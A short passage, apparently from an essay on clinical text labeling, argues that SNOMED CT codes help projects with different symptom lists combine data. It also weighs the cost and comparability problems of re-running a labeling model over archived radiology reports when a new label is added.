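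Codes are still useful when projects with different lists combine their data. McMurry and colleagues treat "fever or chills" as one symptom. If another project records only fever, neither group can tell from the labels how many patients they have in common. If each project attached SNOMED CT codes to its labels, a researcher could see that one label covers two concepts and the other covers one. Each project would map a dozen labels once, which an expert can check by hand, instead of every phrase in every note.

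A short list also covers only the findings its authors thought to include. To add a label, a hospital must run a model over its notes again. At the speed of the Munich pipeline, labeling two million radiology reports would take about ten weeks on one processor, which is feasible for a large hospital. But the original model may no longer be available when the hospital adds the label, and the hospital would then need labels from both models on part of the archive to check whether the old and new results are comparable.
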